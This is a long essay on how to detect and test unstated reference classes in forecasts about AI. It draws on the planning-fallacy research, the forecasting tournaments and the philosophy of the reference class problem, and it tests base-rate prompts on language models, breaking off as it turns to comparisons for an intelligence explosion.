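# Unstated reference classes in forecasts about AI: how to find them and test them

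## The outside view and the reference class

Reference class forecasting predicts an event from the record of similar past events. It grew out of psychological research in the 1970s on how badly people judge their own plans, and intelligence analysts, project planners and AI forecasters have since adopted it. Forecasts about AI that use the method mostly don't name it or show the reasoning behind it. A typical example is "Earlier machines created more jobs than they destroyed, and AI will do the same", which sounds like a simple extrapolation from economic history.

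In that sentence, "earlier machines" is a reference class, the set of past cases from which someone draws a forecast. The speaker has not listed its members. Power looms and tractors are presumably among them, but a listener cannot tell whether spreadsheets or industrial robots are. The sentence also implies that the base rate, the share of cases in the class that had the outcome in question, is at or near 100 per cent. AI is the target case, the future event or system that the forecast is about. It belongs in the class only if it resembles the earlier machines in whatever respect led them to create jobs. The similarity argument is the reason for thinking that it does, and here the speaker offers only the word "machines".

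A listener can accept all of the history and still reject the forecast by denying that AI belongs in the same class as looms and tractors. If it doesn't, they are no evidence either way about whether AI will destroy jobs on balance.

### The inside view and the outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman liked to explain the outside view by telling how he stumbled on it, as he did again in a 2023 interview that the blog Conversable Economist quotes at length. Around fifty years earlier, he and a group at the Hebrew University were writing a high school textbook on judgement and decision making. The work was going well. He asked everyone to write down, separately, when the group would hand a finished book to the Ministry of Education, and all the estimates fell between a year and a half and two and a half years. He then asked one member, an expert on curricula, how other teams had fared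 from the same stage. After some thought, the man said that about 40 per cent of them had never finished, and that he could not think of one that had finished in less than seven or eight years. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared with the others, the expert said it was slightly below average.

The expert's own slip had agreed with everyone else's. He knew about both this project and similar past ones, and which knowledge he used depended on the question he was asked. He wrote his slip from the inside view, which means forecasting from the details and causes at work in the target case, such as the authors, the chapters and the rate of progress. Kahneman's question then led him to take the outside view, which means forecasting from the outcomes of similar past cases and setting aside the details of the target case.

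As a procedure, reference class forecasting has three steps. The forecaster chooses a class of past cases, finds out how they ended, and then places the target case among them, near the middle unless there is some reason to put it higher or lower. For the textbook the class was other teams writing curricula, the record was 40 per cent failures and at least seven years for the rest, and "slightly below average" was the placing. (The record, it should be said, was one man's memory and not a list that anybody had compiled. But the gap between two years and seven is wide enough to survive a good deal of misremembering.)

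Kahneman also said in the interview that choosing the class had been easy in this case but often is not. A forecast for a new film, for example, could use the director's earlier films or other films of the same genre. He saw no single answer, but he thought Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford specialist in the method, would advise taking several classes and thinking more if their statistics disagree.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured the same habit in students. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked when they would submit it. The average best estimate was 33.9 days, but the average thesis took 55.5 days, excluding four students who had still not submitted when the researchers closed their records two semesters later. About seven in ten students finished later than their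 best estimate. The students also gave a date for the case in which everything went as poorly as it possibly could, and fewer than half met even that one. Their estimates were still informative, since students who predicted longer times generally took longer (the correlation was 0.77).

In a later experiment in the series, the optimism disappeared when the researchers told people to connect their past experience with their prediction. Remembering the past was not enough, because people blamed their earlier delays on temporary, external causes that might not recur. Observers predicting how long someone else would take relied more on past experience, and they overestimated the time. So in these studies the outside view removed the optimistic bias but did not make predictions reliably accurate.

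*Planning Fallacy*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives two further results. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before the deadline. In a study of Christmas shopping, one group planned the job in detail and expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group only had to name a date, and expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before Christmas, on average.

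The students could draw on their own earlier essays, which were clearly the same kind of task. A forecaster who compares AI with the power loom has to argue that the two are similar, and the experiments on essays and shopping don't show how to do that.

### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

The Good Judgment Project, a team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, provides better evidence for harder questions. Between 2011 and 2015 it competed in a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, which wanted to find out how to improve forecasts of world events. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities on hundreds of questions. The project scored them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcomes, so a lower score is better.

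The project randomly chose some of its volunteers to take a training module of less than an hour. The module taught them to look for comparison classes (the project's term for reference classes), along with several other habits, such as averaging independent estimates and watching for common biases. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reports that trained forecasters beat untrained ones in all four years, by 6 to 12 per cent. Because volunteers were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the module as a whole helped, but it doesn't show which habits were responsible.

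Chang and colleagues had only weaker evidence that using comparison classes improves forecasts. In the fourth year, they asked trained forecasters to tick a box for each principle they had used in explaining a forecast. Forecasters ticked "comparison classes" for 580 of 6,714 explanations, and the accompanying forecasts had a mean score of 0.17 (lower is better), compared with 0.37 for trained forecasters who ticked no box and 0.49 for the untrained group. Comparison classes was the only one of the ten principles with a statistically significant link to better forecasts after controlling for the others. The difference in scores is large, but forecasters chose when to use a comparison class. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) raises the possibility that questions with a good comparison class are simply easier. Chang and colleagues standardised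 scores within each question, which should remove some of that effect.

A group that includes Tetlock and Mellers themselves later called the box-ticking evidence "far from decisive", because people are poor at reporting their own reasoning. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, studied the written explanations instead. They trained a text classifier on pairs of explanations, one of each pair with a comparison class and one without, and ran it on 69,263 first forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. A forecaster's average classifier score correlated at 0.32 with accuracy over the year, higher than any other feature of the writing that they examined. In a separate tournament with 485 paid online workers, the correlation was 0.18. In the fourth year, the ticked boxes agreed only loosely with the classifier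 (0.29) and predicted accuracy about half as well.

A correlation of 0.32 accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation between forecasters. Because the scores compare each forecaster with others on the same question, easy questions cannot explain much of the correlation. General skill might explain it, since able forecasters do many things well and also write more. The classifier is also limited because it relies on words such as "year", "average", "last" and "between". It can detect that a forecaster consulted a record but not whether it was the right record, which is usually the point in dispute in forecasts about AI.

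The kind of question matters as much as the size of the effect. IARPA asked about geopolitical events, mostly between a month and a year ahead, and chose questions for which a reasonable probability lay between 10 and 90 per cent. A question from a later IARPA tournament asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer ballistic missile between 20 June and 30 September 2019. One forecaster took the inside view and wrote about what Kim Jong Un does when he feels ignored. Another wrote that the last known launch of this kind was in 2017. Missile launches recur and have dates, and this question would be settled by October. There are no past cases of an AI system that can do all human work, and people disagree about what would count as one.

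Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, held that the tournament results are not direct evidence about forecasts of advanced AI. He still thought researchers should use the outside view far more than comes naturally, because forecasters who were accurate on one type of geopolitical question tended to be accurate on very different types, which suggests a general skill. That is a fair reason to try the method on AI. However, the tournaments tested it on short-range forecasts, and in an earlier study by Tetlock, experts' accuracy had fallen towards chance by five years out.

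### The reference class problem

Choosing a reference class is hard, in AI or any other field, because one case belongs to many classes with different base rates. The English logician John Venn pointed out in the nineteenth century that every individual thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. In the twentieth century, Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science who held that probabilities are frequencies, named this difficulty the reference class problem.

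Suppose a doctor wants to know how likely a patient who smokes and runs long distances is to die within ten years. The doctor has two sets of records, with figures invented for this example. Of 1,000 smokers the patient's age, 200 died within ten years (20 per cent). Of 1,000 runners her age, 40 died (4 per cent). Both counts are correct and she belongs to both groups, so what is her chance of dying within ten years?

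The doctor would naturally look next at people who both smoke and run. Suppose 20 people appear in both sets of records. Anywhere from none to all of them could have died, because the other smokers and the other runners could make up the rest of the totals of 200 and 40. The doctor therefore has to count the deaths among the 20. If one died, the rate is 5 per cent, but one more death would have doubled it, so the number is nearly useless. Adding the patient's blood pressure, family history and street would shrink the class further until it held only her. Its death rate would then be either 0 or 100 per cent, and the doctor couldn't know which until the ten years had passed.

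Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist is sensible, but it doesn't settle which class to use in this example. Reliable statistics exist for both smokers and runners, neither group contains the other, and the group of people who do both is too small. In practice, a doctor would also use medical knowledge about what smoke does to the lungs and how far exercise offsets it. This is knowledge of causes, which belongs to the inside view. Forecasters who take the outside view set aside the details of the case once they have chosen a class, but they need some of those details to choose it.

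Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem arises even if probabilities are not frequencies. On the classical interpretation, a probability is a share of equally possible cases, which depends on how one divides up the possibilities. On the logical interpretation, it is the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion, which depends on the evidence one includes. A propensity, the tendency of a set-up to produce a result, varies with how the set-up is described, so "a smoker's body" and "a runner's body" may have different tendencies. Subjectivists take probability to be a person's degree of belief. Those who ask only that beliefs be consistent with one another avoid the problem, but Hájek objects that they do so by giving no guidance on what to believe. If they add that beliefs should follow known frequencies, they must again choose which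 frequencies to use. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) applies the argument to predictions about single cases and also finds that treating probabilities as degrees of belief does not solve the problem.

*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can minimize the problem for someone who estimates many individual probabilities together, as an insurer does, but cannot solve it for an individual. Most of the AI forecasts that people argue about concern a single event, so a forecaster who chooses the wrong class cannot average out the mistake over many other predictions.

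### What people now call the outside view

By 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who two years before had urged researchers to use the outside view more, thought that the term was doing more harm than good among people who discuss AI risk. He listed what he had heard them call by that name. Reference class forecasting was on the list. So were:

- extending a trend line, for instance in world economic output;
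- deferring to experts, markets or conventional wisdom;
- moving an estimate by some amount to correct for a suspected bias;
- averaging several methods with weights chosen by feel;
- a "prior" that came from intuition and not from any set of cases;
- distrust of the strange, as in the remark that all this sounds like science fiction or a doomsday cult.

One writer listed things that people call the outside view and things that they call the inside view, and a well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appeared on both lists. He had the impression, though he did not claim to have measured it, that only about a fifth of the uses of "outside view" he came across involved a reference class.

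Kokotajlo thought most of these methods had their place, but he objected to treating evidence for some of them as support for others because they share a name. Psychologists showed that students predict their finishing dates better when they consult their own record, and the tournaments linked comparison classes with accuracy on questions about the coming year. Someone who says "on the outside view, this seems unlikely", and means that the idea sounds odd, is using those results to support a hunch that none of that research tested. The hunch may be right, but it needs other support. Kokotajlo proposed dropping both "outside view" and "inside view" and naming the method instead, such as a trend, an analogy, deference or a guess.

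Yudkowsky doubted in the comments that new words would help. He predicted that people would relabel whatever they already did as reference class forecasting and keep choosing classes that gave the answers they wanted. Kokotajlo replied that this label at least makes it easier for people to ask the obvious questions of which class was chosen and why.

Another commenter disagreed with the diagnosis. In his experience, speakers nearly always indicate which method they mean, such as a trend or a survey of experts, and when they do not, one can ask. He did object to the word "the", because "the outside view" suggests that there is only one, and he thought saying "an outside view" would be enough to fix this. He also thought that most items on the list reason from how such things usually go, without a causal model of the case. Even distrust of strange claims fits this description if the reference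 class is weird claims on flyers that strangers hand out in the street, nearly all of which are false.

The flyer example helps him less than it seems to. It shows that one can find a class to support almost any intuition afterwards, but nobody has counted the flyers, so the base rate is itself a guess. His point about the tournaments is stronger. Forecasters there mostly managed not to get lost among the dozens of reference classes that any political question admits. They also mostly avoided what Yudkowsky calls reference class tennis, in which each side picks the class that suits it. People can evidently choose classes tolerably well when the questions are political and the scores come back within the year.

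His own example of a neglected outside view came from AI. Some people had argued that AI systems now had roughly the intelligence and computing power of an insect, so human-level intelligence should arrive along with human-level computing power, perhaps soon. He recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec had already judged machines to be at insect level in a book decades earlier, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 1998 that they had reached it in the 1970s. Two or three judgements recalled to make a point are not enough to give a usable rate, but they are a reason to ask how anyone would tell that a machine had reached insect level.

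## How to find an unstated reference class and test it

Before anyone can ask which class a forecaster chose and why, they have to notice that the forecast rests on one. Suppose that a company plans to let an AI system match incoming invoices to purchase orders. A manager objects: "It's just another AI project, and those never work out." (The company, the manager and all their figures are fictional, here and below.)

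### Signs of a hidden comparison

The manager's "never" reveals an unstated reference class, as "always" or "every" would, because these words describe a series of cases. "Just another" places the new project in that series and suggests that nobody needs to examine it closely.

A probability stated without a count is harder to interpret. If the manager says "I'd give it a 10 per cent chance", the number could come from a tally of past projects or from worries about this one, or it could have no clear basis. One can ask "10 per cent of what?" An answer such as "of projects like this" gives a reference class, though a vague one.

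Some speakers put the burden of proof on whoever says the case is new, as in "Why should this one be any different?" A reader of David Manheim's *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), an essay on choosing reference classes, described a real example. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus were estimating whether Ghislaine Maxwell, then in jail awaiting trial, would be alive on 1 January 2021. One of them started from the death rate of American women aged 58, which gave a 0.3 per cent chance of death, and argued that 10 per cent was implausible because it required a 33-fold increase. The reader thought that the death rate was a poor place to start, since most of what mattered in Maxwell's case had nothing to do with natural death. A 33-fold increase needs a special defence only if 58-year-old women are the right class. (She was alive on the day, but both figures had made that likely.)

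These signs can also appear in arguments that don't rely on a reference class. "A bridge with nothing holding it up will always fall" contains "always" but rests on mechanics, and it would be just as convincing to someone who had never heard of a fallen bridge. To check, a reader can remove the past cases from the argument. If a reason for the forecast remains, the forecast has some support besides the reference class.

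### Rewriting the forecast

The next step is to put the forecast into a standard form: X is a K; most Ks had outcome O; so X will probably have outcome O. In the manager's forecast, X is the invoice system, K is "AI projects" and O is "did not work out".

The form is easy to fill in, but the manager then has to name the members of K. He thinks of a chatbot that was rude to customers, a hiring tool that nobody used and a sales forecast that was wrong for a year. He also has to write down the rule he used to choose them, and settles on "any machine-learning system that a firm of about our size put into daily work in the past six years". This rule covers cases he had not thought of, such as the spam filter. Finally, he defines "work out" as "still in daily use a year later".

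Suppose a trade association has a register of 100 such deployments, 30 of which were still in use after a year. The failure rate would then be 70%, rather than the 100% implied by the manager's "never". We would still need to ask whether the invoice system belongs on the list.

Readers of a published forecast usually can't ask its author which reference class was intended, and several may fit the text. The fairest approach is to write down the class that most favors the forecast and test that one. Otherwise, a failed test may only show that the reader guessed the wrong class. If the reader can't list the members of any candidate class, the forecast has no base rate, and its author is drawing an analogy or guessing.

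### Reasons for the similarity

The rewritten forecast still needs a similarity argument, which is the reason for treating X as a K. Five kinds of similarity argument are common in forecasts about technology.

The manager groups his cases because people call all of them AI, and a shared label is the weakest basis for grouping cases. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how little a label can contribute in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), an attack on the whole idea of similarity. Two written letters that both count as an "a" can look less like each other than one of them looks like a "d". Goodman thought the most we can say is that they are alike in being a's, which means only that all a's are a's. Similarly, calling a spam filter and a rude chatbot AI projects tells us only that they share the label, unless the label goes with something that affected how the projects turned out.

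A surface feature that two things share may have no bearing on the outcome. The psychologists Gentner and Smith (2012) give the example of a dishwasher that looks like a clothes dryer but works quite differently. Studying the dishwasher wouldn't help much in predicting how the dryer will break down, but it may be enough to predict whether the dryer will fit under the counter.

Someone arguing from shared cause identifies the cause of the earlier outcomes and claims that it is present again. The manager could say that the old projects failed because staff had to check every answer by hand, and that they will have to do the same with the invoices. This is the most useful kind of argument because other people can investigate both claims.

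Sometimes the cases in a reference class share only the kind of speaker. "The vendor promises to halve our costs, and vendors always promise that" relies on a class of vendors' promises, regardless of product. Stuart Armstrong (2017), in *The Outside View isn't magic*, argues that such classes can be valid even across very different eras, because human bias is a plausible common cause. His example is doctors, who for most of history were educated, authoritative and useless. A record of broken promises is a good reason to discount what the vendor says. But discounting it completely only leaves us with what we knew about the invoice system before the vendor spoke, and gives us no new reason to expect the system to fail.

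Finally, the cases may be points on a trend. One of Manheim's commenters explained that a base rate assumes the level stays the same, while a straight trend line assumes the slope does. Goodman's objection to similarity applies here too. Whatever value comes next, some curve will pass through it and all the earlier points, so the future is certain to resemble the past in some way. A forecaster who extends one curve needs a reason for preferring it to the others.

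People can support the same comparison with different arguments. Someone who expects AI to spread like electricity may argue that economists use the same term for both, or that the obstacles that slowed electricity will also slow AI. Only the second argument is about why electricity spread as it did.

### The selection test

Six tests can show whether a reference class supports the forecast drawn from it. Parts of the list come from philosophy, statistics and arguments among forecasters, but the full list is new and has no track record. A class that fails a test gives the forecast less support, or none, but the forecast may still be true. For example, the manager could be right about the invoice system for reasons unrelated to other projects.

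A reference class passes the selection test if someone who did not know how the cases turned out could have listed its members. The test comes from Richard von Mises, who based a theory of probability on long random sequences and used the term "place selection" for a way of picking items from a sequence without using the outcome under study. Wesley Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, illustrates the idea with draws from an urn of coloured balls, where the outcome under study is red. "Every third draw" and "every draw made under a cloudy sky" are place selections. "Every draw of a red ball" is not, because it uses the outcome, and neither is "every draw of a ball whose colour is at the other end of the spectrum from violet", which also selects the red balls.

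Many everyday words for classes, such as "fad", "bubble" and "false alarm", have the outcome built into them. We can't list this year's fads until they have faded, so knowing that every past fad faded doesn't help us decide whether a new product is one.

The manager's three examples fail the test because he remembered them for going wrong. The register passes if firms entered each system when they switched it on. If they entered systems later, they may have left out embarrassing failures, and the true success rate would be below 30 per cent.

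With famous historical cases, every competent person already knows the outcome. The test then has to be whether the rule mentions only facts that people could have known beforehand. This is a weaker safeguard, since a forecaster who knows the outcomes can try several rules that pass the test and keep the one that gives the list they want.

### The spread test

In his exchange with Kokotajlo about the outside view, Yudkowsky proposed that a forecaster is drawing an analogy, and should not call it the outside view, if the new case is less like the members of the reference class than they are like each other. He called this Rule One. The spread test is a way to check whether the new case is that different.

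Yudkowsky's reason was that in all the successful experiments, the new case was the same kind of thing as the old ones. As LessWrong's *Outside View* summarises his position, two years of Christmas shopping resemble each other far more than the invention of the internet resembles the invention of agriculture. Someone else may group the internet with television and other recent means of communication, and the experiments don't show which grouping is right.

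A commenter in the exchange with Kokotajlo doubted that the distinction between a sample and an analogy was so sharp. Even when forecasting Christmas shopping, he pointed out, someone has to judge that 2021 is like the years from 2011 to 2020, because it isn't drawn at random from a fixed set of years. They also have to choose whether to use the last ten years, all the years since they grew up, or their whole life. He granted that this is much easier than judging when advanced AI will arrive. So whether cases come from "the same bag" is a matter of degree, and the spread test can at most rank classes from close to distant. That ranking is still useful, because the evidence for reference class forecasting comes from close classes.

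Goodman's deeper objection is that counting shared properties cannot measure similarity, because every pair of things shares the same number. His argument treats each possible group of things as a property that its members share. In a universe of three things, A, B and C, A and B belong together in two groups: the pair, and the group of all three. The same holds for A and C, and for B and C. In a universe of n things, any two share exactly 2^(n−2) properties. Some properties must therefore count for more than others, and which ones depends on who is comparing the things. At an airport check-in desk, the pilot cares about a bag's weight and the passenger about its destination. In another of Goodman's examples, two glasses hold clear liquid and a third holds red. The two clear ones look more alike, but a thirsty person would group the red one with one of the clear ones after learning that those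 two hold water, one colored with a drop of food dye, and that the other clear one holds hydrochloric acid.

Psychologists have since shown that similarity can have a precise definition and still depend on context. In Amos Tversky's 1977 model, the similarity of two things is the weight of the features they share minus the weights of the features that only one of them has. These weights vary with the situation, including which other things are being compared. For example, people asked to compare European countries may change their judgements when someone adds a country from outside Europe.

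A forecaster has a fixed purpose, which makes it much easier to decide which features matter. A thirsty person wants to know which glass is safe to drink, so acidity is nearly all that matters and colour is irrelevant. Two people who disagree about a reference class can each list the features they think affected the outcome, then check whether the new case falls within the range of the old ones on those features. They may still disagree, but the disagreement will be about how much each feature affected the outcome.

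Another weakness of the spread test, which neither side raised, is that a very mixed class passes it easily. If the class is "technologies" and includes both the stone axe and the vaccine, its members differ so much that almost anything new falls within their range. The invoice system fits into the register partly because the register is so mixed, containing spam filters, diagnostic tools and chatbots.

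### The cause test

The cause test is whether the shared feature brought about the outcome and whether the target case has that feature. It comes from philosophical work on analogy in science. Paul Bartha's dissertation, *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences*, starts from two conditions that the philosopher Mary Hesse set for a legitimate argument by analogy. First, in the familiar case, the features that both cases are known to share must be causally related to the further feature inferred for the new case. Second, there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation holds in the new case.

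To apply the first condition to the manager's forecast, we need to know why 70 of the 100 deployments failed. Suppose interviews with the firms show that they failed mainly because staff had to read everything the system produced, which took longer than doing the work themselves. Being an "AI project" then mattered only to the extent that AI projects tend to need such checking. Hesse's second condition fails for the invoices, because nobody has to read every match. A short program can compare the amount and order number on each invoice with the company's records. The 70 failures therefore support the manager's forecast much less than they seemed to.

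A shared cause is not always necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes engineers who predict the stresses in a planned structure by building a model with flowing liquid. The flow and the twisting of a solid have different physical causes, but the same equations describe both, and that justifies the prediction. Forecasts about society rarely have equations that good, so the argument for them normally has to rely on shared causes.

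Armstrong thinks that knowing the cause can end reference class tennis. His example is Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A minister who rewards schools for higher test scores could learn from many similar schemes that this tends to go wrong. But people also know the cause, which is that schools can raise scores without teaching children more. Anyone who understands this can predict an exception that the failed schemes alone would not have revealed. A central bank can use interest rates to steer national output because no shoe factory gains anything by falsifying its own tiny part of the total.

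Armstrong's remedy works only where people agree on the explanation, and he says himself that they hardly need the outside view then. People are most tempted to use reference classes where nobody has a good causal model. The figure from Kahneman's curriculum expert could be useful without an explanation of why other teams had failed, because the textbook project was so much like theirs. A forecast depends more on knowing the cause as the target case gets less like the members of the class, so failing to find a cause matters little when the case is close.

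### The subdivision test

Once someone has named a possible cause, they can use the subdivision test if they know whether that cause is present in the target case. They split the class by the cause and count again to see whether the base rate changes.

Salmon made this the centre of his answer to the reference class problem. He called a feature F statistically relevant to an outcome O within a class K if the share of Ks with the outcome changes when one looks only at the Ks that have F. In symbols, F is relevant if P(O | K and F) differs from P(O | K). A class is homogeneous if no relevant feature exists, so that

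P(O | K and F) = P(O | K) for every F,

where F may be any feature that one can identify without already knowing the outcome. Salmon's rule was to assign a case to the broadest homogeneous class it belongs to. Reichenbach's advice pulls in two directions, towards narrow classes and towards reliable statistics. Under Salmon's rule, one narrows the class only when that changes the rate.

Of the 100 deployments in the register, 40 produced output that a program could check, and 24 of those succeeded.

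| Deployments | Number | Succeeded | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Output could be checked automatically | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Output could not be checked automatically | 60 | 6 | 10% |

The invoice system belongs in the second row, so its chance based on the register is 60 per cent, not 30. The overall rate of 30 per cent is correct, but it is an average of two very different groups and is not close to the rate for either. Salmon considered it a serious error to use such an average when one could easily split the class.

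He also warned against splitting for no reason. To estimate whether a man called John Smith will be alive in ten years, one should use his age, sex, occupation and health. If he is a 42-year-old steeplejack with advanced lung cancer, those facts matter a great deal. Splitting by eye colour or licence plate number only leaves fewer cases to compare. The company could look for deployments that handled invoices, in firms in its own city that use the same accounting software, but it might find only two.

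There is no clean rule for when to stop refining a reference class. *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, an essay on statistical evidence in court, proposes borrowing from model selection, the branch of statistics for choosing between simpler and more complicated models of the same data. This suits property valuations, where there are many sales to compare, but a class of only five historical episodes provides little data for the method.

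No one can prove that a class is homogeneous. As Aaron Roth and Alexander Williams Tolbert note in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, the condition covers every possible way of dividing the class, and no finite set of data can check them all. According to *Objective Homogeneity Relativized* (1986), some relevant division always exists unless the rate is 0 or 100 per cent. Salmon tried to rule out divisions that already use the outcome, but he had trouble defining them exactly. In practice, he accepted classes that nobody yet knows how to divide. For example, doctors who suspect that some unknown factor determines which streptococcus infections respond to penicillin can use the overall rate for now, provided they keep looking for that factor.

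The exception for 0 and 100 per cent creates a problem for forecasts that contain "always" or "never". If every member of a class had the same outcome, no subdivision can change the rate. A handful of unanimous cases therefore passes the subdivision test, even if someone picked them for their unanimity. Yudkowsky complained about people who choose five "relevant" events that all ended the same way and announce that a sixth will follow. We need the selection test to rule out such classes.

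### The rival-class test

In the rival-class test, the forecaster checks whether other, equally natural classes give a similar answer. The test develops the advice in Kahneman's interview to compare several classes. If their base rates agree, the choice of class matters less, but if they disagree, the forecaster still needs to defend that choice because the number depends on it.

Agreement between the rates from two reference classes is reassuring only if the classes are different enough. "AI deployments" and "machine-learning deployments" would give the company nearly the same rate because they contain nearly the same cases. The company's own record with new software of any kind would be a better check, since it could easily have given a different rate.

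Manheim shows that a single question can have many reference classes. To estimate how long Kim Jong Un will live, one could start from North Korean men, whose life expectancy he gives as 68. One could also use Kim's family, since his brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Other options are dictators, dictators of small countries, or dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Gaddafi was killed after giving up his weapons programme, though Kim is the only member of that last class. Manheim concludes that each class comes from a model of the world, so demographers would think of one class and political scientists of another. He advises consulting several.

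How to combine reference classes is less clear. A commenter suggested giving each class a weight, but added that the set of possible classes has no clear boundary. With N stocks on the market, one could compare Tesla's with any of 2^N groups of them, and varying the dates would add more. The classes that come to mind are a biased sample. Manheim replied that weights are better than nothing but that a useful model is better still. He recalled a tournament in which he forecast asset prices by reading the probabilities off option prices, and easily beat people who had built models from historical data.

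The lack of a boundary is also a problem for the test. An ingenious critic can always find a class that gives a different answer, so every forecast would fail if every rival class counted. It seems reasonable to admit only rival classes that have passed the earlier tests.

Checking what the counts for rival classes imply together is useful before choosing between them. Roth and Tolbert quote a puzzle by the philosopher Renée Bolinger about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Ten of the spectators are Boy Scouts, and 9 of those paid. Three are Canadians, and 2 of those paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he did not pay is 99 per cent going by all spectators, 10 per cent going by scouts and 33 per cent going by Canadians. The puzzle is meant to show that the evidence supports conflicting answers, but the counts together imply that Alfred paid. Nine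 paying scouts and two paying Canadians would make eleven people, but only ten paid, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian, and Alfred is the only person who is both.

Such luck is rare, but Roth and Tolbert prove that people who make many predictions at once can always do something similar. Suppose that a hospital has two models that predict which patients will have to return. Both models get the average right in every class that anyone has checked, such as smokers or people over seventy, but they often disagree about individuals. The hospital can define a new class from this disagreement, made up of the patients to whom the first model gives a clearly higher risk than the second. Say that there are 1,000 of them, with an average risk of 30 per cent according to the first model and 10 per cent according to the second. The hospital then counts how many came back. If 120 did,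 or 12 per cent, the first model is badly wrong about this class, and the hospital can correct it.

Each correction makes a model more accurate by at least a set amount. Accuracy has an upper limit, so the process has to end, and when it does the two models rarely disagree by much. Bringing two reasonably good models within 5 percentage points of each other on 95 per cent of patients would take something like 800 rounds and 34,000 patient records by this calculation, which is modest for a large health system.

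None of this helps with a single forecast. If one colleague gives the company's only invoice system a 30 per cent chance of success and another gives it 60, they disagree about a single case, and either outcome would be compatible with both numbers. A forecast about the arrival of human-level AI has the same problem, and there is also no register.

### The holdout test

In the holdout test, a forecaster checks whether the class would have predicted cases that have since been settled. Statisticians routinely hold back part of their data, fit a model to the rest and see how well it predicts the part they held back. A forecaster can do much the same with time by picking an earlier date and predicting later cases from only those that were complete by then.

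Suppose the first 60 deployments in the register include 12 successes, and the last 40 include 18. Someone using the class after the first 60 would have expected 20 per cent of the next 40 to succeed, or 8. The actual number was more than twice that. Either the systems have improved or firms have become better at choosing where to use them, and either way the overall rate of 30 per cent is out of date. The company should ask whether the 60 per cent for checkable systems has been changing as well.

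The holdout test means little unless the later cases had no influence on the choice of class. Removing one case at a time from a finished list and checking whether the rest predict it can be informative if the outcomes are mixed. But if all five cases on the list ended the same way, any four will correctly predict the fifth, regardless of how the forecaster chose them. A real test requires cases that turned up after someone fixed the rule for choosing cases, and for great historical changes there may be at most one such case in a lifetime.

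### What happened when researchers gave this advice to language models

Parts of this advice are simple enough to put into a prompt. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, tested them on four language models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events that would be settled in December 2024, after their training data ended. A control prompt asked only for a probability, and another 37 prompts each added or changed something. One told the model to begin with the historical frequency of similar events and then adjust for the details of the case. Another told it to consider how many out of 100 similar cases would have the outcome in question, and a third concerned using several reference classes.

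The researchers used Brier scores, on a scale where a forecaster who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23. The table gives the change from the control prompt, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Prompt | Main analysis | Simpler analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency among similar cases | −0.014 | −0.019 |
| Base rate first, then adjust | −0.011 | −0.016 |
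| Several reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | +0.025 |

In the main analysis, which accounted for differences in question difficulty and between models, no prompt reliably improved the forecasts after correction for the number of prompts. In the simpler analysis, which ignored those differences, the two base-rate prompts passed the threshold, but the prompt about several classes did not. Even if the estimated improvements are accurate, the largest is less than a tenth of the models' average score.

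A second study combined the more promising prompts and added o1 and o1-mini, two models that reason at length before they answer. Again, no combination reliably helped. Asking for both the base rate and the frequency among similar cases gave an improvement of 0.004 in the main analysis, less than either had given alone in the first study.

The "Bayesian reasoning" prompt told the models to start with a prior probability and update it on the specifics. This is close to starting with a base rate and adjusting it, yet the prompt made the forecasts clearly worse. When two versions of nearly the same advice change the score in opposite directions, the wording probably explains much of the effect, and small gains from any one version deserve little trust.

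The questions may also have left little room for improvement. One asked whether it would be warmer at a weather station in Clermont-Ferrand on 15 December than a week before. The base rate for a question like that must be near 50 per cent, and the models' typical forecast was already close to that. The models were from 2024, and newer ones might respond differently. The base-rate prompt also didn't specify which past events were similar, leaving that choice to each model.

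## Three comparisons for an intelligence explosion

People also disagree about which past events are similar, and the whole forecast can depend on which ones they choose. Between 2008 and 2010, three writers who knew the research on the outside view put an intelligence explosion into three different reference classes. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems become good enough at designing AI to set off a rapid run of further improvements. The writers often called this "the Singularity", a word that Hanson, one of the three, used for any sudden jump to faster growth.

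Yudkowsky set out all three classes in February 2010, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. The blogger taw had put belief in the Singularity among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", and claimed that none of these had ever come true. The economist Robin Hanson had compared the Singularity with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and expected economic growth to speed up enormously. Yudkowsky called this exchange reference class tennis and said that, if he had to play, he would pick the origin of life and the change from evolution to human design. He would then conclude that anyone who expected things to go on much as before would look far too cautious.

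### Beliefs in a new world

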